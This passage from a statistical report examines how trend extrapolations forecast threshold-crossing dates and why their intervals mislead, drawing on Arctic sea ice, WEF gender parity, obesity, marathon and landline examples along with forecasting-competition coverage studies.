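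Both models account for about 99.5% of the variation in the data, partly because they include the regular difference between winter and summer, which is much larger than the change from one decade to the next. A model can therefore fit almost perfectly even if it gets the shape of the September trend wrong.

The AIC and BIC, two information criteria similar to the AICc, separate the models more clearly, and both rank a quadratic model first. In the model ranked first by the AIC, August, September and October each have their own curvature and the other nine months share one. The BIC penalizes extra parameters more heavily and ranks a simpler version first, in which August, September and October also share a curvature. But when every month has its own curvature, the BIC ranks the quadratic model below the straight lines. The evidence for a curve therefore depends partly on which months the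 forecaster allows to share a curvature.

Since then, the curve has been less accurate than the line. The published coefficients imply an average September extent in 2026 of about 3.8 million square kilometers for the line and 3.1 million for the curve. According to *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026), from the US National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC), the lowest daily extent of the year was 4.60 million square kilometers, on September 12, so the September average can't be lower than that. Both models predicted too little ice, and the curve missed by more even though it had fitted the earlier data better.

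The choice of curve also affects how precise the date looks. Diebold and Rudebusch simulated thousands of paths from the quadratic model and obtained a distribution centered on 2039 for nearly ice-free conditions, usually defined as an extent below 1 million square kilometers. By their coefficients, the straight line reaches the same threshold around 2060. For an extent of zero, the quadratic model gives a median of 2044 and a 95% range of 2039 to 2053. The straight line reaches zero almost two decades after that range ends.

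The range is narrow because the curve is steep where it crosses the threshold. At about 1 million square kilometers, it is falling by roughly 190,000 a year, compared with 83,000 on the straight line, so the same error in the level shifts the date by less than half as much as it would on the line. If the ice declines more slowly near the end, the range is both too early and too narrow. Climate models project such a slowdown because some thick ice generally remains near the northern coasts of Greenland and Canada in their simulations.

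### Different measures of the same ice

In *When Will Arctic Sea Ice Disappear?*, Diebold, Rudebusch and colleagues (2022) used sea ice area (which counts each cell in proportion to its ice cover), thickness and volume as well as extent. They fitted a straight line to each measure against the atmospheric concentration of carbon dioxide instead of against time. In the medium-emissions scenario they used, the concentration rises faster and faster, so a straight line against carbon dioxide is a steepening curve against time.

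All four measures of the ice must reach zero at about the same time, but their separate trends reach it in different years. Extent reaches zero in 2045, area in 2039, thickness in 2038 and volume in 2026. The line fits volume best, accounting for 90% of the variation, and extent worst, at 80%. Volume therefore had the closest fit and the earliest date, but September 2026 has now passed with millions of square kilometers of ice remaining.

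To reconcile the measures, Diebold and colleagues paired area with each of the others and required both trends in a pair to reach zero at the same time. They then simulated the first September in which the area falls below 1 million square kilometers. The table gives the median year and, in brackets, the years by which the simulated chance of this reaches 5% and 95%.

| Measures | Straight line against carbon dioxide | Quadratic curve against time |
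|---|---|---|
| Area and extent | 2035 (2028 to 2040) | 2038 (2030 to 2048) |
| Area and thickness | 2031 (2026 to 2034) | 2034 (2028 to 2041) |
| Area and volume | 2024 (2022 to 2027) | 2034 (2025 to 2042) |

The ranges in the last column are wider because fitting the quadratic model requires estimating how much the trend bends. In the middle column, the forecaster takes the bend from the emissions scenario and treats it as known, so the narrower ranges reflect a stronger assumption, not better information about the ice.

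Diebold and colleagues prefer pairing area with thickness, and conclude that the September Arctic will very likely be nearly ice-free before the middle of the 2030s. Their dates depend less on emissions than on which measures are paired. A lower-emissions scenario moves the median for area and thickness by only three years, from 2031 to 2034, while pairing area with volume instead of extent moves the median by 11 years.

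*Forecasting the underlying potential governing the time series of a dynamical system*, a 2012 paper on forecasting from trends and seasonal patterns, noted that published forecasts for the loss of summer ice ranged from 2016 to never. The earliest date, 2016, came from extrapolating ice volume estimates from PIOMAS, the modeling system that also supplied the later study's volume data.

### Where the record starts

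A forecaster also has to choose the first year of data. *Impact of Changing Greenhouse Gas Concentrations on Ontario's Climate* (2023) fitted straight lines to Arctic ice extent over different periods:

| Data used | Date the line reaches zero |
|---|---|
| 1979 to 2021 | 2073 |
| 2007 to 2021 | 2585 |
| 2007 to 2022 | 4729 |

Starting in 2007 delays the date by about 500 years, and adding one year to the shorter record delays it by about another 2,000 years. With roughly 4.6 million square kilometers of ice left to lose, these two dates correspond to declines of about 8,000 and 1,700 square kilometers a year. The added year changed the slope by only about 6,000 square kilometers a year, less than a tenth of the long-run rate of decline, but this had a large effect on the date because the slope was already close to zero.

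*Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum* (Thoman, 2026) finds no significant trend in the yearly minimum since 2007. But the 2026 minimum was almost 15% below that of any year before 2007, so a forecaster who starts the record in 2007 leaves out most of the decline and measures only the pause that followed. Starting in 1979 instead means assuming that the pause is a temporary departure from the long-run trend. Twenty yearly figures are too few to decide between these two readings, which give dates centuries apart.

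In athletics, the choice of period can put the crossing in the past. Reinboud's lines for the 100 meters cross in 2068 when fitted to data from 1948 to 1984, but in 1791 when fitted to data from 1985 to 2004, because the gap was widening in the later period.

Shorter records also give different dates by chance, even when the trend has not changed. Suppose a second forecaster uses only the last 20 years of the invented series because they seem more relevant. The estimated drift will typically differ from the 40-year estimate by about 0.005, which changes the wait from 60 years to about 45 or 88. Even if the estimate stayed at 0.015, the confidence interval for the trend's crossing would widen from 37–157 years to about 32–485 years. With ten years of data, the interval would have no upper limit.

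A change in how the share was measured is a good reason to fit the trend from a later year. A recent stretch that looks different from the earlier trend is a weaker reason, because random variation also produces such stretches. Publishing the forecast date for several starting years shows readers how much it depends on that choice.

A model can give stable dates even if its curve is wrong, however. When Diebold and Rudebusch refitted their quadratic model using only data up to 2005, the date for zero ice moved from 2044 to 2042, which they took as a sign that the model was stable and suitable. But both fits assume a quadratic curve, so their agreement can't show whether the decline will keep accelerating.

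### Averaging over models

A forecaster who can't choose between models can combine them by giving each a weight and pooling their simulated dates. If the weights are equal, the variance of the pooled dates is

average variance within the models + variance between their means

The three distributions from the trends in carbon dioxide have means of 2034, 2031 and 2024, and standard deviations of 3.6, 2.5 and 1.6 years. The formula gives a pooled variance of 7.3 + 17.6, or about 25, so the pooled standard deviation is about five years, larger than any of the three. About 70% of the pooled variance comes from differences between the models' means. Five years is probably still too small, because all three models use the same straight-line relationship with carbon dioxide.

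Averaging the central dates and the ends of the intervals instead would hide most of this disagreement. The averaged intervals in the 2021 forecast for computer science have the same weakness.

For the invented series, the band for a ceiling of 100% reaches 45% between 31 and 188 years from now. With a ceiling of 50% and similar yearly variation, the range is roughly 60 to 330 years. Weighting the two ceilings equally gives a pooled range of about 34 to 275 years. The early end comes entirely from the higher ceiling, and the late end mostly from the lower one.

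The weights are hard to justify from the data. A 40-year record would typically shift the odds between the two ceilings by no more than about 20%, because they imply such similar yearly changes over that period. The weights therefore have to come from other evidence, such as how high the share has risen in comparable fields, and the forecaster should publish them with the date.

If the forecaster puts more than 2.5% of the weight on ceilings of 45% or below, which are too low to allow a crossing, the chance of a crossing never reaches 97.5%, so the central 95% interval has no latest date. For example, with weights of 50% on a ceiling of 100%, 40% on a ceiling of 50%, and 10% on ceilings of 45% or below, the median wait is about 88 years and the interval runs from about 34 years to never.

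## How often prediction intervals contain the outcome

If the invented series is a random walk with drift on the logit scale, 95% of future shares will fall inside the 95% interval. This isn't guaranteed for real series, so researchers check intervals by back-testing. They fit a model to the early part of a series, calculate intervals for the rest, and find the fraction of later values that fall inside. This fraction is called the coverage, and it should be close to 95% for a 95% interval.

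### Coverage in the forecasting competitions

The best-known tests come from the M-competitions, contests that the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began in 1982. Participants forecast large collections of real time series, mostly from business and economics, and the organizers compare the forecasts with values they held back.

In *Confidence Intervals* (1987), Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues examined intervals for the 1,001 series in the first competition. In the data used to fit the models, about as many values fell outside the intervals as theory predicts, but many more did in the later data, for the great majority of series, horizons and methods. Using 111 of the same series, Lusk and Belhadjali found that 95% intervals from ARMA models (ARIMA models without differencing) contained only about 80% of the later values.

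Exponential smoothing, which forecasts from averages that give recent values the most weight, has the same problem. In a post on R-bloggers, the statistician Rob Hyndman reports that 95% intervals from these models may contain only 71% to 87% of held-out values.

When 95% intervals contain only 80% of outcomes, four times as many outcomes fall outside them as should. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, their spread is about 1.5 times the one used to calculate the intervals, so the forecaster would need to widen the intervals by about half. For the invented series, widening the band by half changes the range of crossing dates from 31–188 years to about 24–1,100 years, and widening it by a little over 60% leaves the range with no latest date. The right correction for this series could be smaller, because its band already allows for error in the drift, or larger, because the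 competitions tested much shorter horizons.

*The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the fourth competition, which tested 61 forecasting methods on 100,000 series and scored intervals as well as single-number forecasts. Most methods considerably underestimate uncertainty, but according to INSEAD's *Decision makers should rely on hybrid forecasting models*, the two methods with the most accurate forecasts in M4 also got their 95% intervals right, the first methods known to do so.

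Both successful methods combined statistical models with machine learning. The runner-up averaged seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method, using weights that an algorithm had learned from forecasts of held-out data. Using held-out data may have helped with the intervals, because errors on such data include the effects of choosing the wrong model. Makridakis concludes in *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions to the theory* (University of Nicosia) that single methods, whether statistical or machine-learning, are of limited value. People who forecast crossing dates usually rely on a single method, and with only one share to forecast, they have no large collection of similar series to learn from.

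Coverage alone is a poor measure of quality. A forecaster could achieve exactly 95% by giving an interval of 0% to 100% for 19 shares out of 20 and an absurdly narrow one for the last. University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page lists a second measure, the mean scaled interval score, which also takes the width into account. Before scaling, the score for a 95% interval is

width of the interval + 40 × distance by which the outcome missed it

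Lower scores are better, so a forecaster gains nothing by making intervals wider than necessary.

### What the standard formula leaves out

Chatfield explains that the standard formulas for the forecast variance assume that the model is true and its coefficients are known. In practice, the forecaster has searched for the model that best fits the data, which makes the fit look better than it is. Chatfield considers it illogical to calculate the interval as if the chosen model were certainly true when searching through many models admits that the true one is unknown.

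The statistician David Draper assessed ten econometric models that used data up to 1980 to predict the price of oil in 1990. Their forecasts were often very different, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Forecasters normally count only the uncertainty about the future under the model they selected, which in this case made up only about 20% of the total forecast variance. An interval based on a fifth of the variance is 45% as wide as it should be. If the errors are normal and the forecast is right on average, a supposed 95% interval of that width contains the outcome about 62% of the time.

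Intervals can also be too narrow when the forecaster has the right type of model. *Five different sources of error* (2016), a blog post, tested this by simulating data from an ARIMA(1,1,1) model, fitting models to 90 observations and forecasting the next ten. When the software was given the correct orders and only had to estimate the coefficients, the intervals contained slightly fewer outcomes than they should. They contained even fewer when auto.arima also had to choose the orders. Real data don't come from an ARIMA model, so the test probably understates the problem.

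Chatfield considers error in the estimated coefficients less important than error in the choice of model, except when the series has fewer than about 50 observations, and especially when such a series is forecast far ahead. Most forecasts of a yearly share fall under this exception because they extend a short series many years ahead. For the invented series, error in the drift is the larger source of uncertainty beyond 40 years, as the variance formula showed.

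The formula also assumes that the future will behave like the past. Chatfield cites the 1973 oil crisis and the 1990 Gulf War as events that suddenly changed many economic series, and says no method of calculating intervals is likely to succeed after such a change. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), in *Forecasting in social settings*, add that a forecast about social matters can change the outcome. For example, a central bank that forecasts rising house prices may raise interest rates, which lowers the prices. A forecast that women will not reach parity for a century could likewise prompt universities to change how they recruit.

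Chatfield advises keeping the standard formula, stating its assumptions, and reporting 80% or 90% intervals instead of 95% ones, because the extremes depend most on assumptions that are hard to check. For the invented series, an 80% band reaches the threshold between about 38 and 113 years from now. This range is easier to use than the 95% band's 31 to 188 years, but it leaves out the same sources of error.

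Wider intervals can be better. Chatfield describes two models that both fitted the same data plausibly. One assumed the series would return to a fixed average. The other, an ARIMA(1,1,0) model, allowed shocks to change the series' level permanently and gave much wider intervals. The series then rose sharply, and the wider intervals proved more realistic.

### Damped trends

A trend that continues unchanged is another assumption that forecasters can test. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, developed a method that makes the trend fade as the forecast goes further ahead. If the latest level is S and the latest trend is T, the forecast m steps ahead is

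S + (φ + φ² + … + φ^m) × T

where φ is the damping parameter. At φ = 1, the forecast is a straight line. If φ is between 0 and 1, each step adds less than the one before, and the forecast levels off at

S + T × φ / (1 − φ)

This is the forecast of an ARIMA(1,1,2) model without a constant. Wang and colleagues' ARIMA(2,1,2) model for computer science authors has a drift that never fades.

A damped forecast reaches the threshold only if T × φ/(1 − φ) is larger than the gap. In the invented series, the gap is 0.898 on the logit scale and the trend is 0.015 a year, so φ has to be above about 0.984. The table shows the effect of damping the trend from today onward:

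| Damping parameter φ | Share after 10 years | Long-run share | Forecast reaches 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no damping) | 27.9% | 100% | 60 years |
| 0.99 | 27.8% | 59.5% | 92 years |
| 0.985 | 27.7% | 47.2% | 161 years |
| 0.98 | 27.6% | 41.0% | never |
| 0.95 | 27.2% | 30.7% | never |

Damping therefore has much the same effect as a ceiling. If the trend loses 1% of its strength each year, the crossing comes 32 years later, and if it loses 2%, the central forecast never reaches the threshold. But after ten years, the first four forecasts differ by no more than about 0.3 percentage points, less than a typical random change in one year.

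Individual paths can cross the threshold even when the central forecast does not. With a damping factor of φ = 0.98 and the usual random steps, the share has about a 19% chance of being above 45% in 100 years, compared with 98% without damping. Both figures assume the forecaster knows the trend exactly.

Gardner and McKenzie tested damping on the 1,001 series from the first competition. One step ahead, the average absolute error was 8.3% with damping and 8.7% with a straight-line trend. At 18 steps, a horizon used only for monthly series, the errors were 21.7% with damping and 24.8% with a straight-line trend. Straight-line forecasts tended to overshoot at long horizons.

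The evidence for damping the trend in yearly series is weaker. Gardner and McKenzie looked separately at 111 of the series, including 20 yearly ones, most of which had a strong trend. The fitting procedure damped the trend in only about a fifth of the yearly series, and forecasts for the yearly series were, on average, about as accurate with either method. Another method, which damped every series, produced forecasts well below the actual values when the trend was strong. A forecaster who damps every trend automatically may therefore predict a crossing too late, or fail to predict one that will happen.

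A later study, Gardner and McKenzie's *Why the damped trend works* (2009), found damping in many more yearly series. They fitted the method to 3,003 series from the third competition. The best-fitting trend was damped in 84% of the series when the starting trend came from the first five observations, and in 70% when it came from the whole fitting period. For yearly series alone, the figures were about 71% and 57%.

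These counts include any φ below 1, even one very close to 1, so they do not show how strong the damping was. A starting trend based on five observations can also be too steep by chance, and the software will then fit the rest of the series better by damping the trend. With starting values from the whole period, the most common results for yearly series were a random walk with undamped drift (24%), which is the model used for the invented series, and a random walk with damped drift (21%). A forecaster with a short yearly record should therefore show the crossing date with and without damping.

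### Horizons as long as the record

The competitions provide little evidence about forecasts several decades ahead. In the first and third, the organizers scored forecasts only up to six years ahead for yearly series, eight quarters ahead for quarterly series and 18 months ahead for monthly series. Most of the series are amounts such as sales or output, and few are shares. *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts* shows one exception, the ratio of civilian employment to the working-age population.

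Longer forecasts are difficult to test because a 50-year record contains five separate ten-year changes, two 25-year changes and only one 50-year change. Using overlapping periods adds data points but little information, since the changes from 1970 to 2010 and from 1971 to 2011 share 39 years.

A single 50-year change cannot show how much 50-year changes vary. A random walk with drift estimates that variation from yearly changes, which it assumes are independent. If fast years tend to follow other fast years, its long-range intervals will be too narrow.

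Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, designed intervals for this situation. They describe a series by its average and a small number of slow waves, and discard the faster fluctuations, which may be a poor guide to long-run behavior. In a record of T years, the waves have periods of 2T, 2T/2, 2T/3 and so on. For the invented 40-year series, the periods are 80, 40, 27, 20 years and so on, so only one wave is longer than the record. A forecast 60 years ahead depends mostly on slow movements, and 40 years of data contain very little information about them.

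Müller and Watson also treat the persistence of the series as unknown. They consider possibilities ranging from growth that soon returns to a stable average to growth that wanders without returning, and weight the resulting forecasts by how well each possibility fits the slow waves. They then widen the intervals where necessary so that the intervals contain the outcome at least as often as stated, whichever of these possibilities is true.

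Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested simplified versions of these methods alongside standard models. They used 136 yearly series covering ten economic variables in up to 18 countries, most with about 150 years of data. They fitted each model to the first 48 years, forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward a year and repeated the process. They used 68% intervals because the data contain too few extreme outcomes to test 95% intervals.

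Six of the variables are growth rates or returns, such as growth in output per person. A forecast of average growth gives a forecast of the final level, so these results also apply to the models in this report. For example, treating yearly growth as independent is the same as treating the logarithm of the level as a random walk with drift. The table gives the median coverage across the series for these six variables, and a well-calibrated model would score 68%:

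| Model for yearly growth | Equivalent for the level | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent from year to year | d = 1 with drift | 50% | 42% | 27% |
| Depends partly on the previous year | d = 1, p = 1, with drift | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| Müller and Watson's model with unknown persistence | d can be a fraction, up to 2 | 73% | 67% | 58% |
| Random walk | d = 2 | 95% | 98% | 100% |

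The random walk with drift gave intervals that contained the outcome too rarely, especially at longer horizons. The d = 2 model's intervals were so wide that they contained almost every outcome. Allowing growth in the random walk to depend on the previous year made its intervals about 1.4 times as wide at ten years and 1.6 times as wide at 50, and brought coverage close to 68% at the two shorter horizons. On a score that penalizes both width and misses, the widened intervals did about as well as the original ones.

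The independent model did better on output growth, productivity growth and stock returns, where its assumption was reasonable because they have little correlation from year to year. At ten years, it performed about as well on these series as the models that allow for correlation. It may suit women's share of authorship less well, because Bittmann and Bornmann found long periods of faster and slower growth. With only 40 yearly changes, automatic selection will often miss this persistence and choose the model with the worst long-range coverage among those with d = 1.

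Lunsford and West found no model that was well calibrated for 50-year forecasts. This conclusion is uncertain because each series allows at most two 50-year forecasts that do not overlap. If the two outcomes were independent, a well-calibrated 68% interval would contain both in 46% of series, one in 44% and neither in 10%, so coverage would vary widely between series. Using many countries reduces the uncertainty less than one might expect, because most of them went through the same wars and depressions.

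The only share among the ten variables was investment as a proportion of national output, available for seven countries. Lunsford and West grouped it with interest rates and exchange rates, which also tend to stay high or low for many years. For this group, intervals from a random walk without drift had median coverage of 70% at ten years and 72% at 25. But at 25 years, coverage was below 39% in a quarter of the tests and above 84% in another quarter, so good median coverage offers little assurance about any one series.

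### Newer models and distribution-free intervals

Recent forecasting systems are trained on large collections of series and can forecast a new one without first being fitted to it. Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out that some give only a fixed set of percentiles for each future date, such as the 10th to the 90th. These provide an 80% interval but not a reliable 95% one, which requires the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. Other systems simulate whole paths, which are needed to forecast when a share will cross a threshold, but the spread of the paths reflects only the system's estimate of uncertainty. Perez-Diaz and colleagues expect any such system to be wrong in some respects for real data, and recommend checking how often its intervals contain the outcome on data it was not trained on.

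A technique called conformal prediction can correct the intervals without assuming that errors follow any particular distribution, such as the normal. In the simplest version, the forecaster makes forecasts for held-out data and ranks the errors by size, ignoring their direction. With 19 of these errors, the 95% interval is the new forecast plus or minus the largest one. If the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20, it has a one in 20 chance of being the largest, so the interval contains the outcome at least 95% of the time.

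This guarantee fails if the trend changes, because new errors will then tend to be larger than past ones. Suppose a forecaster has the correct 95% intervals for the invented series when the drift is 0.015 a year, and the drift then falls to zero without the forecaster knowing. Coverage drops to about 65% for forecasts ten years ahead and 11% for forecasts 40 years ahead. Adaptive versions widen the intervals after a series of misses, which helps someone who makes a new forecast every day but not someone predicting a single crossing 60 years away, who has no such feedback.

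Short records are a problem even if the trend stays the same. The simplest version needs at least 19 past errors to give a finite 95% interval. For ten-year forecasts, collecting 19 errors from separate periods would take 190 years, plus the years needed to fit the first model. Fitting the model to the first 20 years of the invented series leaves only two separate ten-year periods.

Adler and colleagues studied the calibration of the newer forecasting systems, and Achour and colleagues applied conformal methods to those systems. Perez-Diaz and colleagues note that both studies examined coverage only for each date separately, which is not enough for forecasting when a share will reach a threshold.

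A band that contains the entire future path 95% of the time would give a valid 95% interval for the crossing date. A path inside the band cannot reach the threshold before the upper edge does, and must reach it by the time the lower edge does. Conformal methods can produce such bands, but they need held-out periods as long as the forecast, so a 40-year record is too short for a 60-year forecast.

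## Forecasts checked against later data

Some forecasts are old enough to check against later data. Other forecasters publish a new date almost every year, so readers can see how much the date changes with each new figure.

### A date that changes every year

The World Economic Forum has scored countries on equality between women and men since 2006. To forecast when the world will reach parity, it divides the remaining gap by the average yearly progress since 2006, according to its *Global Gender Gap Report 2022*.

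The forecast for 2026 is easy to reproduce. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Gender Parity Still 120 Years Away* (2026), the score for the 97 economies tracked since 2006 rose from 64.2% to 69.4% in 20 years. That gives:

- yearly progress: (69.4 − 64.2) / 20 = 0.26 points
- waiting time: (100 − 69.4) / 0.26 = about 118 years

The published figure is 120 years, and rounding explains most of the difference. Applied to successive years of data, the same method has given these waits:

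| Year of publication | Wait for overall parity | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 83 years | 2099 |
| 2018 | 108 years | 2126 |
| 2019 | 99.5 years | 2119 |
| 2021 | 135.6 years | 2157 |
| 2022 | 132 years | 2154 |
| 2023 | 131 years | 2154 |
| 2024 | 134 years | 2158 |
| 2025 | 123 years | 2148 |
| 2026 | 120 years | 2146 |

In 2016, parity was estimated to be 83 years away, as Myers reported in *The gender gap calculator*. Ten years later the estimate was 120 years, so the implied date had slipped by 47 years, from 2099 to 2146.

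The forecasts for single dimensions of the index have moved further. *More than a Lifetime Away* (2019), a press release from the Forum, put economic parity 257 years away, up from 202 the year before, although the economic score had fallen only from 58.1% to 57.8%. The forecast then rose to 268 years in 2021 and fell to 151 in 2022 and 135 by 2025.

The order in which regions are forecast to reach parity can reverse between reports. In December 2019 the World Economic Forum put gender parity 151 years away in North America and 71 years away in South Asia. Fifteen months later, its *Global Gender Gap Report 2021* gave 61.5 years for North America and 195.4 for South Asia.

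### Why a fraction of a point moves the date by decades

A new score changes both the gap and the average progress it is divided by. If the score is lower than the last one, the gap grows and the average progress shrinks, and both changes lengthen the wait. The change in progress matters more because the score has gained only 5.2 points since 2006, so losing half a point removes almost a tenth of that gain.

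If the score rises by 0.6 points from 2026 to 2027, the same calculation gives a wait of about 109 years. The wait is 124 years if the score doesn't change and 142 years if it falls by 0.6 points. A single year's result can therefore move the forecast by more than 30 years.

A fall of that size occurred in 2021. The overall score is the average of four scores, for economic opportunity, education, health and politics. The political score fell by 2.4 points, which lowered the average by 0.6 points, the whole decline. In *It will take another 136 years to close the global gender gap*, the Forum blamed the pandemic for the longer wait. But the economic score rose slightly, and the Forum acknowledged in its 2021 report that its economic data did not yet fully reflect the pandemic.

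The political score fell mainly because setbacks in a few large countries outweighed progress in 98 smaller ones. The Forum weights countries by population, according to the notes to the 2021 report.

The list of countries also affects the date. The forecasts use only countries that have appeared in every edition, and that group shrank from 107 in 2021 to 97 in 2026. The World Economic Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report 2024* used 101 countries and estimated a wait of 134 years. The *Global Gender Gap Report 2025* used 100 and estimated 123 years, attributing the drop to faster progress. But the 2024 score for those 100 countries implies a wait of about 128 years rather than 134, so around half of the drop seems to have come from the change of countries or from revised data.

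The Forum calls its method stable, and most of the changes to it have been small. In 2018 it removed a $40,000 cap on the incomes it uses, and in 2022 it updated an education indicator, which it describes as a minor change. Even minor changes matter, though, because a difference of 0.1 points in the 2006 score can move the date by about two years.

### Checking the 2016 forecast

The Forum still estimates that parity is more than a century away, but ten years of data are enough to check the 2016 forecast. If the 2006 score was about 64.2%, the forecast wait of 83 years implies that the score had risen about 3.8 points to about 68.0% by 2016. At that pace, it would have reached about 71.9% after another decade. It reached 69.4%, a gain of about 1.4 points, which is little more than a third of the gain the forecast implied.

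*20 years on and gender gap parity is fracturing* (Gibson, 2026) also reports that progress was faster in the first decade than in the second. A forecaster who used only the second decade would put parity more than 200 years away. The political score is now lower than it was in 2016, so a straight line from the 2016 score through the current one would never reach parity.

The slowdown may still be due to chance. The few yearly changes that the Forum has published suggest that the yearly change has a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 points. The 2016 forecast was based on only ten years of data, so with that much variation, a shortfall of 2.5 points after ten years is about 1.4 standard deviations of the forecast error, which is not unusual.

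The Forum gives no interval with its dates. With the same standard deviation, the 95% confidence interval for yearly progress in 2026 is about 0.085 to 0.435 points, which corresponds to a wait of 70 to 360 years. Every headline figure since 2016 falls inside this range. The drop from 134 years in 2024 to 120 in 2026, which made news, is far too small to show that parity has come closer.

### An average that reaches 100% too soon

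The Forum scores each indicator, such as seats in parliament, by dividing the figure for women by the figure for men and counting any result above 1 as 1. If women hold 25% of the seats, the score is 25/75, or 33%. Raising their share from 25% to 30% adds about 10 points to the score, while raising it from 45% to 50% adds about 18 points. A steady rise in women's share therefore produces an accelerating rise in the score, which a straight-line forecast does not capture.

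Cox (2026), in *We're Still 120 Years From Gender Pay Equality*, applies the date to pay in the headline, although wages are only one part of one of the four dimensions. The dimensions have very different dates of their own, and these are inconsistent with the overall date. The last column of the table extends each dimension's line from the 2025 report by 123 years, the wait that the report gave for overall parity:

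| Dimension | Score in 2006 | Score in 2025 | Published wait | Score on the line after 123 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 90.8% | 95.7% | 17 years | 127% |
| Economic opportunity | 55.1% | 60.7% | 135 years | 97% |
| Politics | 14.3% | 23.4% | 162 years | 82% |
| Health | 96.3% | 96.1% | none | 95% |

The four scores in the last column average about 100%, but only because education is at 127%. The index caps scores at 100%. With that cap applied to education, the average after 123 years is about 93%, and three of the four gaps are still open.

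An average of scores capped at 100% reaches 100% only when every score does. If past trends continued, the political gap alone would delay overall parity for 162 years from 2025, and the health gap would delay it forever because the health score has fallen slightly since 2006. The Forum described the time needed to close the health gap as "undefined" in 2021 and 2022, but still published a date for closing the overall gap.

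### Every American adult overweight by 2048

*Will all Americans become overweight or obese?* (2008), a study led by Youfa Wang of Johns Hopkins University, extended the trend in national health surveys in a straight line. It projected that 86.3% of American adults would be overweight or obese by 2030, and all of them by 2048.

The researchers based the line on three surveys, from 1976–1980, 1988–1994 and 1999–2004. They left out a 1971–1974 survey because the share had not risen significantly between it and the next one. Leaving it out made the trend steeper.

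The biostatistician Donald Berry objected, as Rice had with the Olympic sprint, that straight lines eventually give impossible results. He added that genetic differences would keep some people from becoming overweight. Wang replied that the study only showed what would follow from its assumptions and was not designed to predict the future. However, the study used the word "predicted", and Wang also said that the aim was to send a message to public health officials.

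The trend line puts the share of adults who are overweight or obese at 66% in 2004 and about 80% in 2022, a rise of about 0.76 points a year. In the same national survey for August 2021 to August 2023, the share was a little over 70%, so it had risen by roughly six points since 2004 instead of 14. To reach 86.3% by 2030, it would have to rise from there more than twice as fast as the line.

The forecast was too high mainly because it assumed that the rapid rise of the 1980s and 1990s would continue, and the rise slowed. Its impossible end point attracted most of the ridicule, but a logit line through the same starting and ending levels, which never reaches 100%, also gives too high a figure for 2022, about 78%. Wang and colleagues' more sophisticated projection, based on the whole distribution of body weight, gave 78.9% for 2030. That is closer, but to reach it the share would still have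 to rise much faster than it has since 2004. Both of these methods also assume that the earlier rise would continue in some form.

### Women's marathon times

In *Will women soon outrun men?*, Whipp and Ward (1992) fitted straight lines to the average speeds of world-record runs. In the marathon, the men's record speed was rising by 9.18 meters per minute each decade and the women's by 37.75. Extended forward, the lines crossed in 1998, at a finishing time of 2:01:59. For distances from 200 to 1,500 meters, they crossed in the first half of the 21st century.

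Whipp and Ward said that they could not resist extrapolating despite the pitfalls, that the result seemed improbable at first, and that only the future would show whether progress was slowing. The idea spread despite these caveats, and The Conversation's *Will women ever be able to compete against men in Olympic events* cites a 1996 poll in which two thirds of Americans believed the top women would one day beat the top men.

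At the end of 1998, the men's marathon record was 2:06:05 and the women's was 2:20:47. By December 2020, the records were 2:01:39 and 2:14:04. The gap had narrowed very slowly, with the women's record going from 11.7% slower than the men's to 10.2% slower. If the women's record had continued along its earlier trend line, it would have been about 1 hour 39 minutes in 2019.

The women's line was already wrong when *Nature* published it. The slopes and crossing point imply a women's record of about 2:10:30 at the start of 1992, but the actual record had been 2:21:06 since 1985. A straight line fitted to several decades of records can keep showing improvement after the record has stopped falling, because the earlier years still determine most of its slope.

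Data on more runners would have been a better guide. *The gender difference in distance running performance has plateaued* (1998), by Sparling and colleagues, examined world rankings from 1980 to 1996, and more than half of those years came before the 1992 forecast. According to the Los Angeles Times article *In Running, 'La Difference' May Be Genetic, Study Suggests*, the study compared the 100 best men and the 100 best women each year and found men about 11% faster in both the 1,500 meters and the marathon, with little change over the period.

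Women's marathon records improved so quickly before that because many more women trained and competed once races opened to them. Women could not officially enter marathons for much of the 20th century, and the Olympics had no women's marathon until 1984, as Sports Performance Bulletin's *Will women ever outpace men?* describes. Races could open to women only once, but extending the line meant assuming that the records would keep improving at the same rate after women had caught up.

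Forecasts that assume a limit can also be wrong. The same article describes a model, fitted to the best marathon times since 1908, in which women's times level off at 2 hours 15 minutes. The 2019 record was almost a minute faster, so the limit was wrong, although by far less than the straight-line forecast.

The dates forecast for shorter races have not yet arrived, but the records so far give little support to the forecasts. In December 2020, the women's records from 200 to 1,500 meters were still 10.6% to 12.3% slower than the men's. The women's 200-meter record dated from 1988 and the 800-meter record from 1983. The 1992 letter helped inspire the forecast for the 2156 Olympic sprint, according to HealthDay's *Women Will Outsprint Men at 100 Meters*.

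### A joke that turned out too cautious

Some extrapolated shares reach their threshold earlier than forecast. One example began as a joke that, by the obesity forecast's logic, 130% of American adults would have no landline telephone by 2048.

In 2008, about 16% of American adults lived in homes with mobile phones but no landline. A straight line from that share to the joke's 130% in 2048 rises by 2.85 points a year and reaches 50% around 2020. In the US government's National Health Interview Survey, the actual share passed 50% in late 2016, more than three years before the date on the line. By late 2022 it was about 73%, compared with 57% on the line.

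An S-shaped curve would have been wrong in the other direction and given a date about four years too early. The share was about 3% in 2003, so its logit rose by roughly 0.36 a year over the next five years. At that rate, the share would have reached 50% around 2012 or 2013.

Neither curve was especially accurate. When the actual share reached 50%, the straight line was at only about 41%. But the line was rising by almost three points a year, so its date was only about three years off. Adoption of a new technology is much easier to forecast than gender parity, because the share moves quickly and the forecaster has to look only about a decade ahead.

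The landline trend line gave a useful date only for the 50% threshold. It passes 100% in 2037, which is impossible for a share, and growth in the real share has to slow long before then.

### Why remembered failures are a biased sample

The obesity and marathon forecasts are famous because they were surprising and wrong. Few people write about a correct forecast that a share would rise from 40% to 45% in eight years. Well-known examples are therefore a poor guide to how often extrapolation fails.

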